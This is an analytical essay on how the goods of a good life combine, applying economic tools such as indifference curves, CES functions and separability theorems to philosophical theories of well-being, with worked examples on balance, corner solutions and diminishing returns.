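# Complementarity, diminishing returns and balance among the components of a good life

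## What well-being is made of, and how its parts might combine

Well-being is whatever is good for a person in itself. Theories of well-being mostly try to say which things these are, and common answers include pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement. A theory that names more than one good still leaves open how they combine. One good may fully make up for a shortage of another, more of a good may add less when a person already has a lot of it, or some goods may be worth little without the rest. Philosophers have given much less attention to how goods combine than to which goods belong on the list, although how they combine can determine which of two lives is better.

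Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, agree that only pleasure and achievement make a life better. They compare two lives from Sarch's *On the Objectivity of Welfare* (2009), a doctoral dissertation in philosophy. Jerry spends most of his life reading a trashy magazine with enormous enjoyment and accomplishes nothing. Kerry enjoys the same sort of thing a quarter as much, but also has an equal amount of success in worthwhile projects. If Jerry's pleasure comes to 40 units, even after a discount for the worthlessness of its object, then Kerry has 10 units of pleasure and 10 of achievement. Ana adds up the units and ranks Jerry's life well ahead, 40 to 20. Ben thinks Kerry's life is better, because Jerry's lacks something that more magazine-reading would never supply. They rank the lives in opposite orders even though they agree on every fact about both lives and on what is worth having.

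### Components and causes

What is good for a person is narrower than what is good. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood imagines a college student, Korva, who can either keep eating factory-farmed meat or give it up, which would somewhat harm her health and her friendships. If there are strong moral reasons against buying such meat, giving it up is morally better, but continuing to eat it is still better for Korva. A life can also be highly meaningful or excellent without being better for the person who lives it. Ana can therefore reply that Ben perhaps finds Kerry's life more admirable than Jerry's and has mistaken that for its being better for Kerry. Any argument that starts from intuitions about whole lives could rest on the same mistake.

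A component of well-being is something that makes a life better in itself. Much of what people would call good for them only causes components. Heathwood's examples include winning the lottery, seeing the dentist twice a year and warm hugs. He tests them by imagining each without its usual effects: the winner loses every penny in a foolish investment, the dental patient has no teeth, and the hug goes to someone who wants only to be left alone. The benefit disappears each time, so it was not in the thing itself. Some things are both component and cause. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, counts significant achievement as a component, and thinks that difficult, extended achievements count for more than easy, narrow ones. But he points out that a lesser achievement may do someone more good on balance, because it brings more pleasure or helps a friendship.

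Much of the everyday evidence that goods complement each other, or have diminishing returns, is about what causes the components of well-being rather than how those components combine. People learn more from an hour of study when they have slept well, but that would be true even if well-being were a plain sum of its components. Likewise, the tenth hour at the piano may give less pleasure than the first simply because the player is tired. It does not follow that a given amount of pleasure is worth less to someone who has already had a lot of it.

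### The main theories

The usual division of theories of well-being into three families follows Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*. According to hedonism, well-being consists only in the balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire theories, it consists in getting what one wants, which can happen without one knowing it. According to objective list theories, several goods benefit people whatever their attitudes to them. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice, 2013) gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples.

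Other views fit the division less neatly. Life-satisfaction theories make well-being depend on a person's overall judgement of how well their life is going. Social scientists widely measure this judgement, though philosophers have paid it less attention, as the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) notes. Perfectionism is the view that certain things are good for people because they perfect human nature. Hybrid theories make well-being consist of a worthwhile thing together with a favourable attitude to it, as when someone has knowledge and enjoys having it.

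The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates the question of which things constitute well-being from the question of why they are good for people. A perfectionist and an objective list theorist might list the same goods and disagree only about why they are good. We could answer both questions and still not know how to compare a life that has more of one good with a life that has more of another. This gap can go unnoticed because the theories agree about easy cases. The Happier Lives Institute observes that someone happy, successful, wise and loved does well on every plausible theory. But such a person has plenty of every good, and how goods combine affects the ranking of two lives only when neither has more of everything.

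### From a list to a welfare function

A welfare function is a rule for working out how well a life goes from the amounts of its components. Ana's rule is to add them up. If the rule counted only the component a life had less of, Jerry would score 0 and Kerry 10, even though the list of components would be the same. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, describes a milder case in which someone might believe that knowledge and virtue each have some value alone but enormous value together. Another person could accept the same two goods but deny that either increases the other's value.

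As far as Sarch knew, nobody who had proposed a theory with several components had worked out its mathematics, including David Brink and T. M. Scanlon, whose proposals are well known. *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure*, a later article on the same theory, repeats the complaint and argues that the mathematically simplest version fails.

The simplest version is the sum. It makes the strong assumption that enough of one good can make up for even a complete lack of another, so it is less neutral about how goods combine than it looks. On this view, Jerry's life could become as good as one likes if he enjoyed his magazine enough. A life of immense success with no enjoyment would also be extremely good for the person living it, whereas Sarch finds such a life cold and detached and grants it only a small positive value. He concedes that the objection about Jerry may not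 trouble readers who do not share his reaction to the case. The fault, if there is one, need not lie in addition itself. A sum would also stop Jerry's life from getting better without limit if each further amount of a good added less and the good's total contribution had a ceiling.

Arguments about what belongs on the list can also rest on the unstated assumption that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Parfit found this assumption in a familiar argument for hedonism. Some hedonists ask whether knowledge, rational activity or the awareness of beauty would be good for someone who didn't enjoy them and didn't want them to continue. They answer no, and conclude that only the enjoyment was valuable. That conclusion follows only if the assumption is true. Someone who rejects hedonism will also answer no if they think that knowledge and enjoyment are worth little apart but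 a great deal together.

The standard test for components has a similar weakness. Heathwood and Hooker both compare two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of the candidate good. Several of Heathwood's comparisons involve Giles, who is in a coma and will soon die. Neither a slightly healthier kidney nor a flicker of consciousness benefits Giles, so Heathwood removes health and consciousness from the list. But Giles has almost nothing else in his life at that point, so a good that counts only in combination with others would fail the test here even if it matters in an ordinary life. Tests on fuller lives run the opposite risk, since an added good may improve the life only because of what is already there.

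Hooker thinks the components are separable, meaning that pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy can each benefit a person without the others. Even if he is right, it does not follow that their benefits simply add up. Achievement could be worth something to a friendless person but more to someone with friends. Woodard sketches a theory with this structure, in which enjoyment always counts for something but counts for more when the thing enjoyed is better.

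*Is value additive?* supports the view that one can always find how good something is overall by adding up how good or bad each of its features is, though it describes this view as unpopular in both ethics and economics. One way to defend the view is to count combinations of goods as additional goods. Someone who thinks knowledge is worth more when enjoyed can list enjoyed knowledge as a separate good, alongside knowledge and enjoyment, and still add up the values. The drawback is that the items on the list no longer vary independently, since nobody can have enjoyed knowledge without having the other two. Part of the dispute about adding is therefore about what counts as a single good.

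More fundamentally, Scanlon suspects that there is no general rule to find. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a theory of well-being would have to explain how the different elements of well-being compare, and he expects no such theory because so much depends on context. The encyclopedia's reply is that people do weigh these elements, as when someone considers a well-paid job far from friends and family. This shows that people make comparisons, but not that they follow one stable rule. Still, a welfare function can express at least one kind of dependence on context. For example, how much achievement makes up for a lost friend may depend on how many friends are left.

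Whether well-being adds across goods is also a separate question from whether it adds across time. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman denies that the well-being in a life is the sum of the well-being in its moments. A life that starts badly and improves might be better than one that starts well and declines, even if the two have the same total. Someone could accept this and still think that pleasure and knowledge simply add at any given moment.

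### Three questions and ten hours

There are three questions here: which goods count, how much each one weighs, and what kind of rule combines them. Ana and Ben agree about which goods count, and so far their disagreement could be about weights. If a unit of achievement weighs four times as much as a unit of pleasure, a weighted sum gives Jerry 40 and Kerry 50, so Ben could be adding up the goods just as Ana does.

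We can distinguish the two explanations by adding another life. Suppose Mary has 40 units of achievement and no pleasure, and Ben ranks Kerry above both Mary and Jerry. Let *a* and *b* be the positive weights on a unit of pleasure and a unit of achievement. Kerry beats Jerry only if 10*a* + 10*b* > 40*a*, which means *b* is more than three times *a*. Kerry beats Mary only if 10*a* + 10*b* > 40*b*, which means *a* is more than three times *b*. Both cannot be true, so no fixed weights reproduce Ben's ranking, and his disagreement with Ana must be about shape.

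Choosing units carefully does not remove the problem. Sarch suggests setting them so that a reasonable person would be indifferent between one unit of happiness with no success and one unit of success with no happiness. This fixes the exchange rate at only one point, near the bottom of the scale. If a life already has forty units of happiness and no success, the shape determines whether one unit of happiness still trades for one of success. Complementarity, diminishing returns and balance are all possible features of the shape. The rest of the discussion is about shape, and covers weights only where they change what a given shape implies.

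The simplest setting in which to compare shapes is a person dividing ten hours between two goods, *x* and *y*, which might be pleasure and knowledge. Each hour spent on a good yields one unit of it. If no hour is wasted, *x* + *y* = 10, and the options run from ten units of *x* and none of *y* to the reverse, with five of each in the middle. The fixed yield is deliberately unrealistic. It excludes tiredness, practice and anything else that might make the tenth hour produce less or more than the first, as well as hours that serve both goods at once, as a walk with a well-informed friend might. This leaves only the question of how much the resulting amounts are worth together. If the two goods have equal weight, the plain sum is 10 however the person divides the time, so Ana has no reason to recommend one division over another. Anyone who thinks five hours on each good is better or worse than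 ten hours on one therefore rejects the plain sum, and the weights cannot be the reason.

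## Substitutes, complements and diminishing returns, and what a maximizer chooses

An indifference curve is the set of all mixes of goods that make a life equally good. The trade-off rate between two goods is how much of one makes up for losing one unit of the other. Suppose Kerry has 10 units of pleasure and 10 of achievement. Ana adds the two amounts, so for her the lives as good as Kerry's are those with a total of 20. These lives form a straight line from 20 units of pleasure and no achievement to 20 units of achievement and no pleasure, and one unit of achievement always makes up for one unit of pleasure. Ben might multiply the two amounts instead. The lives as good as Kerry's would then be those with a product of 100, such as 20 units of pleasure with 5 of achievement, or 40 with 2.5. This curve never reaches a life that has none of one good, so no amount of magazine-reading could make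 Jerry's life as good as Kerry's.

Economists developed both ideas to describe consumers. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, defined the trade-off rate, which they called the marginal rate of substitution, as the quantity of one good that would just compensate someone for losing a marginal unit of another. A marginal unit is very small, though whole units work for illustration. Hicks and Allen wanted a theory that did not depend on measuring satisfaction, because choices show only which of two options a person prefers. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 record the same ranking of five options equally well.

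Economists replaced the principle that each further unit of a good brings less satisfaction with the principle that, as a person gives up one unit of a good after another, each loss takes more of the other good to make up. Multiplying the amounts of two goods to get a life's value has this property. Suppose Kerry has 10 units each of pleasure and achievement. The first unit of pleasure lost takes about 1.1 units of achievement to make up, the drop from 5 units of pleasure to 4 takes 5, and the drop from 2 to 1 takes 50. On a graph, the indifference curve bends towards the origin. When curves bend this way, a mix of two equally good lives is better than either, so the view is balance-valuing. Halfway between (20, 5) and (5, 20) is (12.5, 12.5), whose product is about 156 rather than 100. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has used indifference curves this way to state views about well-rounded lives.

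### Five ways to value the same ten hours

A maximizer is any chooser that picks the feasible option with the highest value. Its choice in the ten-hour example depends on the welfare function. Let the weights be 0.6 on *x* and 0.4 on *y*, with each hour still yielding one unit, so that *x* + *y* = 10.

Under the linear function, 0.6*x* + 0.4*y*, the goods are perfect substitutes because 1.5 units of *y* always make up for one unit of *x*. Spending all ten hours on *x* scores 6, an even split scores 5, and spending all ten on *y* scores 4, so the best choice is (10, 0).

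An additive function with diminishing returns keeps the two contributions separate but makes each further unit count for less. In 0.6√*x* + 0.4√*y*, for example, the first unit of *x* adds 0.6, the second about 0.25 and the tenth about 0.1. The total is highest when the last few minutes spent on each good add the same amount. A small increase in *x* adds value at the rate 0.3/√*x*, and a small increase in *y* adds it at the rate 0.2/√*y*. These rates are equal when √*x* is 1.5 times √*y*, so *x* is 2.25 times *y*, and the best division of ten units of time is about (6.9, 3.1).

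The product form, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, is *x*^0.6 · *y*^0.4. A one per cent increase in *x* raises well-being by about 0.6 per cent, and a one per cent increase in *y* raises it by about 0.4 per cent, however much of either there already is. The best choice divides the hours in proportion to the weights, with six for *x* and four for *y*. A life that lacks either good scores zero, as it did when Ben multiplied.

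The minimum form, or Leontief form, counts only the good that a life has less of. The best division is (5, 5), and from there an extra unit of either good alone would add nothing. The weights no longer affect the result unless we use them to set the proportion in which a life needs the goods. For instance, taking the smaller of *x*/0.6 and *y*/0.4 makes (6, 4) best. The weights then describe how much of each good is needed relative to the other, as a bicycle needs two wheels for one frame, and not how valuable each good is.

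Finally, some functions score highest when all the hours go to one good. With 0.6*x*² + 0.4*y*², each further unit of a good adds more than the unit before. Ten hours on *x* score 60, ten on *y* score 40 and an even split scores only 25. Setting the two rates equal, as in the square-root case, now gives the worst division, (4, 6), which scores 24. Hicks and Allen explained that if the indifference curves bow outward from the origin, a point where the rates match is a point of least satisfaction.

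### One formula for all five

A single formula covers these cases:

W = (a·x^r + (1 − a)·y^r)^(1/r)

The number *a* is the weight on *x*, and *r* sets the shape of the function. Setting *r* to 1 gives the linear function. Setting it to one half gives the square of the square-root function above, which ranks lives the same way as the square-root function itself. As *r* approaches 0, the formula approaches the product form, and as *r* falls without limit, it approaches the minimum. Values of *r* above 1 reward extremes. The sum of squares corresponds to *r* = 2, and as *r* rises without limit, the value of a life approaches the amount of whichever good it has most of.

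The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula entered economics in a 1961 paper on capital and labour by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow, according to *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020). *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) uses it as a common framework for indices that combine such things as income, health and education. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one good replaces another. It is the percentage change in the proportion of the two goods divided by the percentage change in the trade-off rate, measured along an indifference curve. It is infinite for perfect substitutes, because the trade-off rate never changes, and zero when a life needs the goods in fixed proportions.

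In this formula the elasticity has the same value everywhere. The amount of *y* that makes up for a small loss of *x*, per unit lost, is

(a / (1 − a)) · (y/x)^(1 − r)

so a change of one per cent in the trade-off rate goes with a change of 1/(1 − r) per cent in the proportion of *y* to *x*. The elasticity is therefore 1/(1 − r). In the ten-hour example a person can exchange the goods one for one, so at the best mix the trade-off rate must also be one. It follows that *x*/*y* equals *a*/(1 − *a*) raised to the power of the elasticity. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, that is 1.5 raised to that power.

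| Form | *r* | Elasticity of substitution | Best division of ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | infinite | (10, 0) |
| Slightly bent | 0.8 | 5 | (8.8, 1.2) |
| Square-root | 0.5 | 2 | (6.9, 3.1) |
| Product | 0, as a limit | 1 | (6, 4) |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | (5.5, 4.5) |
| Minimum | −∞, as a limit | 0 | (5, 5) |

The weights are the same throughout the table, so the shape alone determines whether a weight of 0.6 means doing only that component or doing slightly more of it. When *r* is above 1, the elasticity formula gives a negative number, which Hicks and Allen excluded because it conflicts with their principle about compensation.

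Ben's ranking requires a fairly mild departure from adding. He ranks Kerry (10, 10) above both Jerry (40, 0) and Mary (0, 40). Kerry scores 10 for every *r* and every pair of weights, because the formula is a kind of average. With equal weights and *r* = 0.5, Jerry and Mary also score exactly 10. Unequal weights don't help Ben, since they favour whichever of the two has only the heavier good. So his ranking requires *r* below one half, or an elasticity below 2. For instance, he could add the cube roots of the amounts. A single good can then still make up for the complete lack of another, but it takes more than 80 units of pleasure alone to beat Kerry's life. If *r* is zero or less, no amount is enough. Sarch's complaint that a sum lets plenty of one good compensate for having none of another therefore applies to every *r* above zero, including the square-root form.

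The formula gives every pair of goods the same elasticity, and Decancq and Lugo see no reason why years of health should be as easy to replace with education as with income. One remedy is nesting, which combines some goods using one value of *r* and then combines the result with the other goods using a different value. The formula also excludes some additive functions, such as those in which a good contributes nothing when it is absent and never more than a fixed maximum. If *r* is above zero, a good's contribution grows without limit, as √*x* does. If *r* is zero or less, a life that has none of one good gets the lowest possible score, however much it has of the others.

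Economists often call two goods "gross complements" when the elasticity of substitution is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1, as Growiec and Muck do for capital and labour. This is different from saying that each good adds more when there is more of the other. An index can also have *r* = 1 without being linear in the goods themselves. Decancq and Lugo note that the United Nations' 2005 Human Development Report denied that gains in income could make up for losses in life expectancy, although the Human Development Index was then a plain average of its components. But income entered that average as a logarithm, so each further dollar counted for less. With the same weights for both countries, an extra year of life expectancy was worth nearly 7,000 dollars of income per head in Belgium and about 300 in Côte d'Ivoire. The ratio of two goods' weights equals the rate at which they trade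 off only if the function is linear and the goods enter it on scales that rise equally steeply.

### Why a linear function picks a corner

A corner solution puts everything into one good and the minimum into the rest. A linear function leads there because each hour spent on a given good always adds the same amount. Moving one of the ten hours from *y* to *x* loses 0.4 and gains 0.6, so well-being rises by 0.2 with every hour moved and is highest when all ten go to *x*. In symbols, substituting *y* = 10 − *x* turns *ax* + (1 − *a*)*y* into 10(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*x*. This is a straight line in *x*, and a sloping straight line is highest at one of its ends.

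The argument extends to any number of goods. A good's value per hour is its weight multiplied by the number of units an hour spent on it yields. A maximizer spends every hour on the good with the highest value per hour and none on the others, even if one is a close second.

The slope 2*a* − 1 changes sign at *a* = 0.5, so a tiny change in the weights can move all ten hours from one component to the other. With *a* = 0.501 the best division is (10, 0), and with *a* = 0.499 it is (0, 10). At exactly 0.5 all divisions tie, as they did when Ana had no reason to recommend one over another. The same change in the weights moves the best division by about two minutes for the square-root form and about one minute for the product form.

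The flip barely changes the linear score. If the correct weight is 0.501, the wrong corner scores 4.99 instead of 5.01. Choosing a corner matters much more if the linear function is a proxy for something else. Under the product form both corners score zero, so a person who cared about a mix would lose everything at either one, however carefully they had estimated the weights.

### The shape of the feasible set

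The corner result relied on a straight frontier as well as on linearity. The frontier, the outer edge of the feasible set, was straight because an hour always yielded one unit. Suppose instead that tiredness sets in, so that *h* hours on a good yield √(10*h*) units. The first hour yields 3.2 units, five hours yield 7.1 and all ten yield 10. Any division of the ten hours gives amounts that satisfy *x*² + *y*² = 100, a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin. Ana, who adds with equal weights, now has a reason to recommend balance, because five hours on each good give a total of 14.1, while ten hours on one give 10.

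With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the best point on the quarter circle is about (8.3, 5.5), which takes 6.9 hours on *x* and 3.1 on *y*. The square-root welfare function gave the same timetable on the straight frontier. So a person who tires but values every unit of a good equally divides ten hours the same way as a person who never tires but values further units less. Their timetables don't show which of them has diminishing returns in well-being, so people's mixed lives are weak evidence about how goods combine unless we also know what their time could have produced.

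The frontier can also bend the other way. Skills often develop best with concentrated practice, and someone who divides their time may become good at nothing. Let *h* hours yield *h*²/10 units, so that ten hours still give 10 units but five give only 2.5. The square-root function is balance-valuing and favoured a mix on the straight frontier, but here the square root exactly undoes the squaring. Well-being becomes linear in hours, and with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 all ten hours should go to *x*. That scores about 1.9, against 1.6 for an even split. If units rose even more steeply with hours, the best choice would be a corner, with all the hours on one component, even under equal weights. Under the product form a corner scores zero, and the best timetable is still six hours for *x* and four for *y*.

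The best choice therefore depends on how both the indifference curves and the frontier bend. When that choice is a mix and neither curve has a kink there, the trade-off rate equals the rate at which the frontier lets a person turn one good into the other. For a consumer, the frontier's rate is a ratio of prices, as Hicks and Allen observed, and for someone with ten hours it depends on how productive the hours are. But a point where the two rates are equal is not always the best choice. If the frontier bends towards the origin more sharply than the indifference curves do, moving away from the point in either direction is an improvement, and the best choice is at a corner. A person can therefore think that a balanced life is better than an equally demanding mixture of extremes and still be right to specialize, because the balanced life within reach contains so much less in total.

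### Whether complementarity depends on the scale

It is natural to describe Ben as thinking that pleasure and achievement are complements, meaning that each adds more to well-being when there is more of the other. The economists Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto defined complementary goods this way. Diminishing returns concern one good at a time. We cannot tell from a ranking of lives, even a complete one, whether two goods are complements in Edgeworth and Pareto's sense.

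Consider the function √*x* + √*y*, its square and its logarithm. All three put lives in exactly the same order, since a larger sum always has a larger square and a larger logarithm. Here are the values they give to four lives:

| Life (*x*, *y*) | √*x* + √*y* | Its square | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.69 |
| (4, 1) | 3 | 9 | 1.10 |
| (1, 4) | 3 | 9 | 1.10 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 16 | 1.39 |

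On the first scale, adding three units of *x* to a life produces a gain of 1 whether that life has one unit of *y* or four. The cross-effect, meaning the effect of one good on how much the other adds, is therefore zero. On the second scale, the gain rises from 5 with one unit of *y* to 7 with four, so the goods are complements. On the logarithmic scale, it falls from 0.41 to 0.29, so each good reduces how much the other adds.

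Hicks and Allen gave the general formula for how the cross-effect changes when we replace φ, a function that represents a ranking, with F(φ), where F always increases. The new cross-effect is F′ times the old one, plus F″ times the product of what a little more of each good adds to φ. F″ is positive if F curves upwards and negative if it curves downwards, so the second term can cancel or reverse the first. For example, Ana regards the goods as perfect substitutes, but squaring her sum makes them look like complements, because (*x* + *y*)² contains the term 2*xy*.

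Chambers and Echenique (2006), in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, thought this argument right in spirit but incomplete, since it only shows that rescaling can change the cross-effect at a chosen point. They proved that any consistent ranking of a finite grid of bundles, if more of any good is always better, can be represented by a scale on which no cross-effect is negative. Such a function is called *supermodular*. So nobody can refute complementarity by pointing to such a ranking. *Infinite supermodularity and preferences* extends the result to a much stronger form of complementarity.

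Without the condition that more is always better, some rankings exclude complementarity. Chambers and Echenique show this with an example in which having plenty of either good is enough, so that (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) are equally good and all better than (1, 1). Once a life has plenty of one good, the other adds nothing, and no rescaling can make it add something.

Complementarity becomes meaningful when the size of differences in well-being is meaningful, not just the ranking of its levels. Chambers and Echenique give the example of the economist Gary Becker's model of marriage, in which couples produce a measurable surplus, and whether the partners' characteristics are complements affects which pairings make the total surplus largest. A similar question arises when we compare well-being between people. If we can give three units of *x* either to someone with one unit of *y* or to someone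 with four, who would benefit more depends on which of the three scales in the table we use.

Gambles could also help to fix a scale. One gamble is a coin toss between (1, 1) and (4, 4), and a second is a coin toss between (4, 1) and (1, 4). On the first scale, both average 3. On the squared scale the first gamble is better, 10 to 9, and on the logarithmic scale the second is better. Someone who prefers the first gamble, where the goods are high together or low together, could give this as a reason to call them complements. But this reasoning is sound only if a gamble is exactly as good as the average well-being of its outcomes. A person who is cautious about well-being itself will prefer the second gamble even if the goods have no effect on each other.

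The bend of the indifference curves does not depend on the scale of well-being. Rescaling changes the number attached to each curve but not the curve itself, so the trade-off rates and a maximizer's choice under certainty stay the same. All three functions in the table make (5, 5) the best use of ten hours. Diminishing returns, like complementarity, do depend on the scale. The fourth power of √*x* + √*y* gives the same ranking as √*x* + √*y*, but in a life with no *y* it equals *x*², so each unit of *x* adds more than the one before.

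The bend in the curves depends on how we measure the goods. If we measured each good by the square root of its present amount, the square-root function would become linear and its curves would be straight lines. The ten-hour example avoids this problem because it defines one unit as what an hour produces. Pleasure and knowledge in general have no such obvious unit, so a claim about the elasticity of substitution between them is only as clear as the scales used to measure them.

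Hicks and Allen defined complements without using a scale of satisfaction. Their definition requires at least three goods. With only two, a person who loses some of one must gain some of the other to stay equally well off, so the two are always substitutes to some degree. Suppose there are more goods, books become cheaper, and a person gives up just enough income to be no better off than before. They buy more books. If they also buy more reading lamps, and less of everything else, then books and lamps are complements relative to everything else. Among three goods, at most one pair can be complements in this sense. The definition is workable for consumer choice, but it isn't what people mean when they say that pleasure is worth more in a life that also contains achievement.

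### When three or more goods can simply add

An additive function is practical because it lets us work out what each good contributes without knowing anything else about the life. Whether a ranking of lives allows this depends on separability. A group of goods is separable if the ranking of different amounts of those goods doesn't depend on the amounts at which all other goods are held fixed. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) traces this condition to work by Wassily Leontief in 1947, Gerard Debreu in 1959, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964.

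Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an example where separability fails. A commuter with ten gallons of petrol would rather have a car than a bicycle, but without petrol she would rather have the bicycle. Her ranking of cars and bicycles depends on a third good, so those two do not form a separable group. A ranking of lives could fail in the same way. Perhaps a little more pleasure is better than a little more knowledge for someone with close friends to share it with, and worse for someone without any. Pleasure and knowledge would then not be separable from friendship, and no function that adds up separate contributions from the three could reproduce the ranking, whatever weights or diminishing returns we gave it.

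Debreu proved the central theorem around 1960 in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Suppose that a continuous function can represent a ranking, and that at least three goods make a difference to the ranking. Then an additive function represents it if and only if every group of the goods is separable. Each good may still have diminishing returns of its own. Bergstrom adds that the additive function is unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point. So if we choose a scale on which the goods add, the ranking settles whether each good has diminishing returns on that scale. But we chose the scale to make the cross-effects zero, which does not show that it measures how much better one life is than another.

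The number of groups to check grows quickly, from six proper groups with three goods to thirty with five. A theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman reduces the number of checks needed. If two overlapping groups are separable, then so are their union, their overlap, the part of each that lies outside the other, and those two parts combined. With three goods, it is enough to check that pleasure and knowledge form a separable group and that knowledge and friendship do too. Pleasure and friendship must then also form one, and the ranking is additive.

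Gorman's theorem requires strict separability, and *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples where the theorem fails without it. Strict separability excludes the minimum form, in which a life's value equals the smallest of its amounts of pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Under this form, changing the amount of friendship never reverses a ranking of mixes of pleasure and knowledge. It can only turn a preference into a tie, as when a life has so little friendship that more pleasure and knowledge make no difference. Those ties are enough to violate strict separability, and the minimum form is not additive.

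There are many pleasures and many kinds of knowledge, so treating pleasure or knowledge as a single component assumes some separability. Bergstrom proves that a single number can stand for a group of goods only if the group is separable from the rest. If the comparison between the pleasure of company and the pleasure of music depends on how much someone has achieved, then no single quantity called "pleasure" can go into the welfare function, and the theory would have to list the pleasures separately.

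Separability also explains why a few simple forms are so common. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022) restates a result that Uzi Segal and Joel Sobel published in 2002. Suppose there are three or more goods, that swapping their amounts makes no difference, and that the ranking satisfies a limited kind of separability and some further conditions. Then the value of a bundle can only be its smallest amount, its largest amount, or the sum of the same increasing function applied to each amount. Interchangeability is a strong assumption for goods as different as friendship and knowledge.

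With only two goods, separability is a very weak condition, because if more of each good is always better, each is automatically separable from the other. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) notes that we then have to assume a further condition, which follows from the others when there are three goods. Bergstrom states one version, called double cancellation, and tests it on the function *x* + *y* + *xy*². This function ranks (1, 1) level with (3, 0), and (3, 2) level with (8, 1). If the goods simply added, we could add these two equations and cancel what appears on both sides, and (1, 2) would have to be level with (8, 0). But the function gives them 7 and 8, so no rescaling makes this ranking additive.

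Replacing *xy*² with *xy* changes the result. The function *x* + *y* + *xy* appears to show complementarity, since each good has some value alone and the two have extra value together, much as in Woodard's example of knowledge and virtue. Adding 1 turns it into (1 + *x*)(1 + *y*), whose logarithm is a sum of two separate contributions, each with diminishing returns. Neither step changes how lives are ranked. A person who holds that the two goods are worth more together than apart can therefore agree about every comparison between two lives with a person who holds that each good matters less the more of it one has.

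## Whether more of the same good adds less and less

A person's tenth holiday in a year may do them less good than the first because they enjoy it less. Pleasure itself has diminishing returns only if the tenth holiday does them less good even though they enjoy it just as much.

### Satiation and diminishing returns

Satiation occurs when each further amount of money, food or time produces less of a good than the amount before. Adaptation is similar but slower, as when the pleasure of a bigger house fades because its owner gets used to it. Crisp's *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), which defends hedonism, discusses Justin Gosling's example of a person who enjoys a whiff of scent but would feel sick if it lingered. The longer experience would be worse, but only because it would contain less pleasure. Satiation also applies to knowledge, since a tenth biography of Napoleon teaches a reader less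 than the first did, even if each new piece of knowledge is worth as much as ever.

Many hedonists accept satiation but deny that pleasure has diminishing returns. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bentham measured the value of a pleasure mainly by its duration and intensity. On the natural reading, an hour of pleasure is twice as good as half an hour of equal intensity. Hedonists think that an experience is good for someone because it is pleasant, so if two minutes are equally pleasant, it is hard to see why one would be better than the other, even if the person had enjoyed much more pleasure before one of them.

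However, a hedonist need not accept this. *The Philosophy of Well-Being*, a textbook, points out that hedonism as usually stated leaves open exactly how duration and intensity determine a pleasure's value. A hedonist could say that well-being is the square root of total pleasure. Like any such rescaling, this would leave the ranking of lives unchanged and affect only the size of benefits and the evaluation of gambles. Diminishing returns matter more for someone who believes in several goods, because they affect how much pleasure it takes to make up for a loss of friendship.

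### Very long lives

Testing whether a good has diminishing returns requires equal units of it, which a long series of identical days provides. *Oysters and Experience Machines* (Kraut, 2017) discusses an early example by the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who compared a rich human life with an "oyster-like" one that has very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart held that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough.

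In Crisp's version, a soul waiting in heaven can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn will be successful, popular and cheerful, and will die at seventy-seven. The oyster's only experience is a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but it can live as long as the soul likes. Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986) offers a similar choice between a Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, and a Drab Eternity in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Many people choose Haydn and the Century of Ecstasy, though some accept that a long enough oyster life would be better.

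If well-being depends only on total pleasure, diminishing returns can't explain the usual choice of Haydn's life over the oyster's. However steeply the returns diminish, more pleasure still adds some well-being, and an oyster that lives long enough has more total pleasure than Haydn. Even if well-being approaches a ceiling without reaching it, the oyster ends up slightly ahead.

The explanation is more likely to succeed if returns diminish with time, so that later years count for less however pleasant they are. Suppose we multiply the intensity of a life's pleasure by some function of its length, *T* years. Let the intensity be 1,000 for the ecstatic life and 1 for the drab one.

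| Function of length | Value of the Century of Ecstasy | When the drab life overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | 100,000 | after 100,000 years |
| √*T* | 10,000 | after 100 million years |
| ln(1 + *T*) | about 4,615 | after more than 10^2004 years |
| *T*/(*T* + 50) | about 667 | never |

The square root and the logarithm grow ever more slowly but without limit, so they only delay the point at which the drab life overtakes the ecstatic one in value. The last function stays below 1, so the drab life's value does too, however long that life lasts. Anyone who would choose the Century over a drab life of any length must therefore assume that the drab life's value has an upper limit, not just that it has diminishing returns.

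The ceiling also limits the value of very good lives. On the last function, a second century of ecstasy adds only 133 to the 667 from the first, and an eternity of ecstasy is at most one and a half times as good as a century. People who find that too low could say that mild pleasures approach a ceiling while richer goods keep their value for longer. Kraut describes a similar view, on which the oyster's pleasure adds less and less towards a limit, while further human goods lose value slowly enough, or late enough, for a normal human life to be better than the oyster's. But then each kind of good has its own curve, so the explanation depends on differences of kind as well as on diminishing returns.

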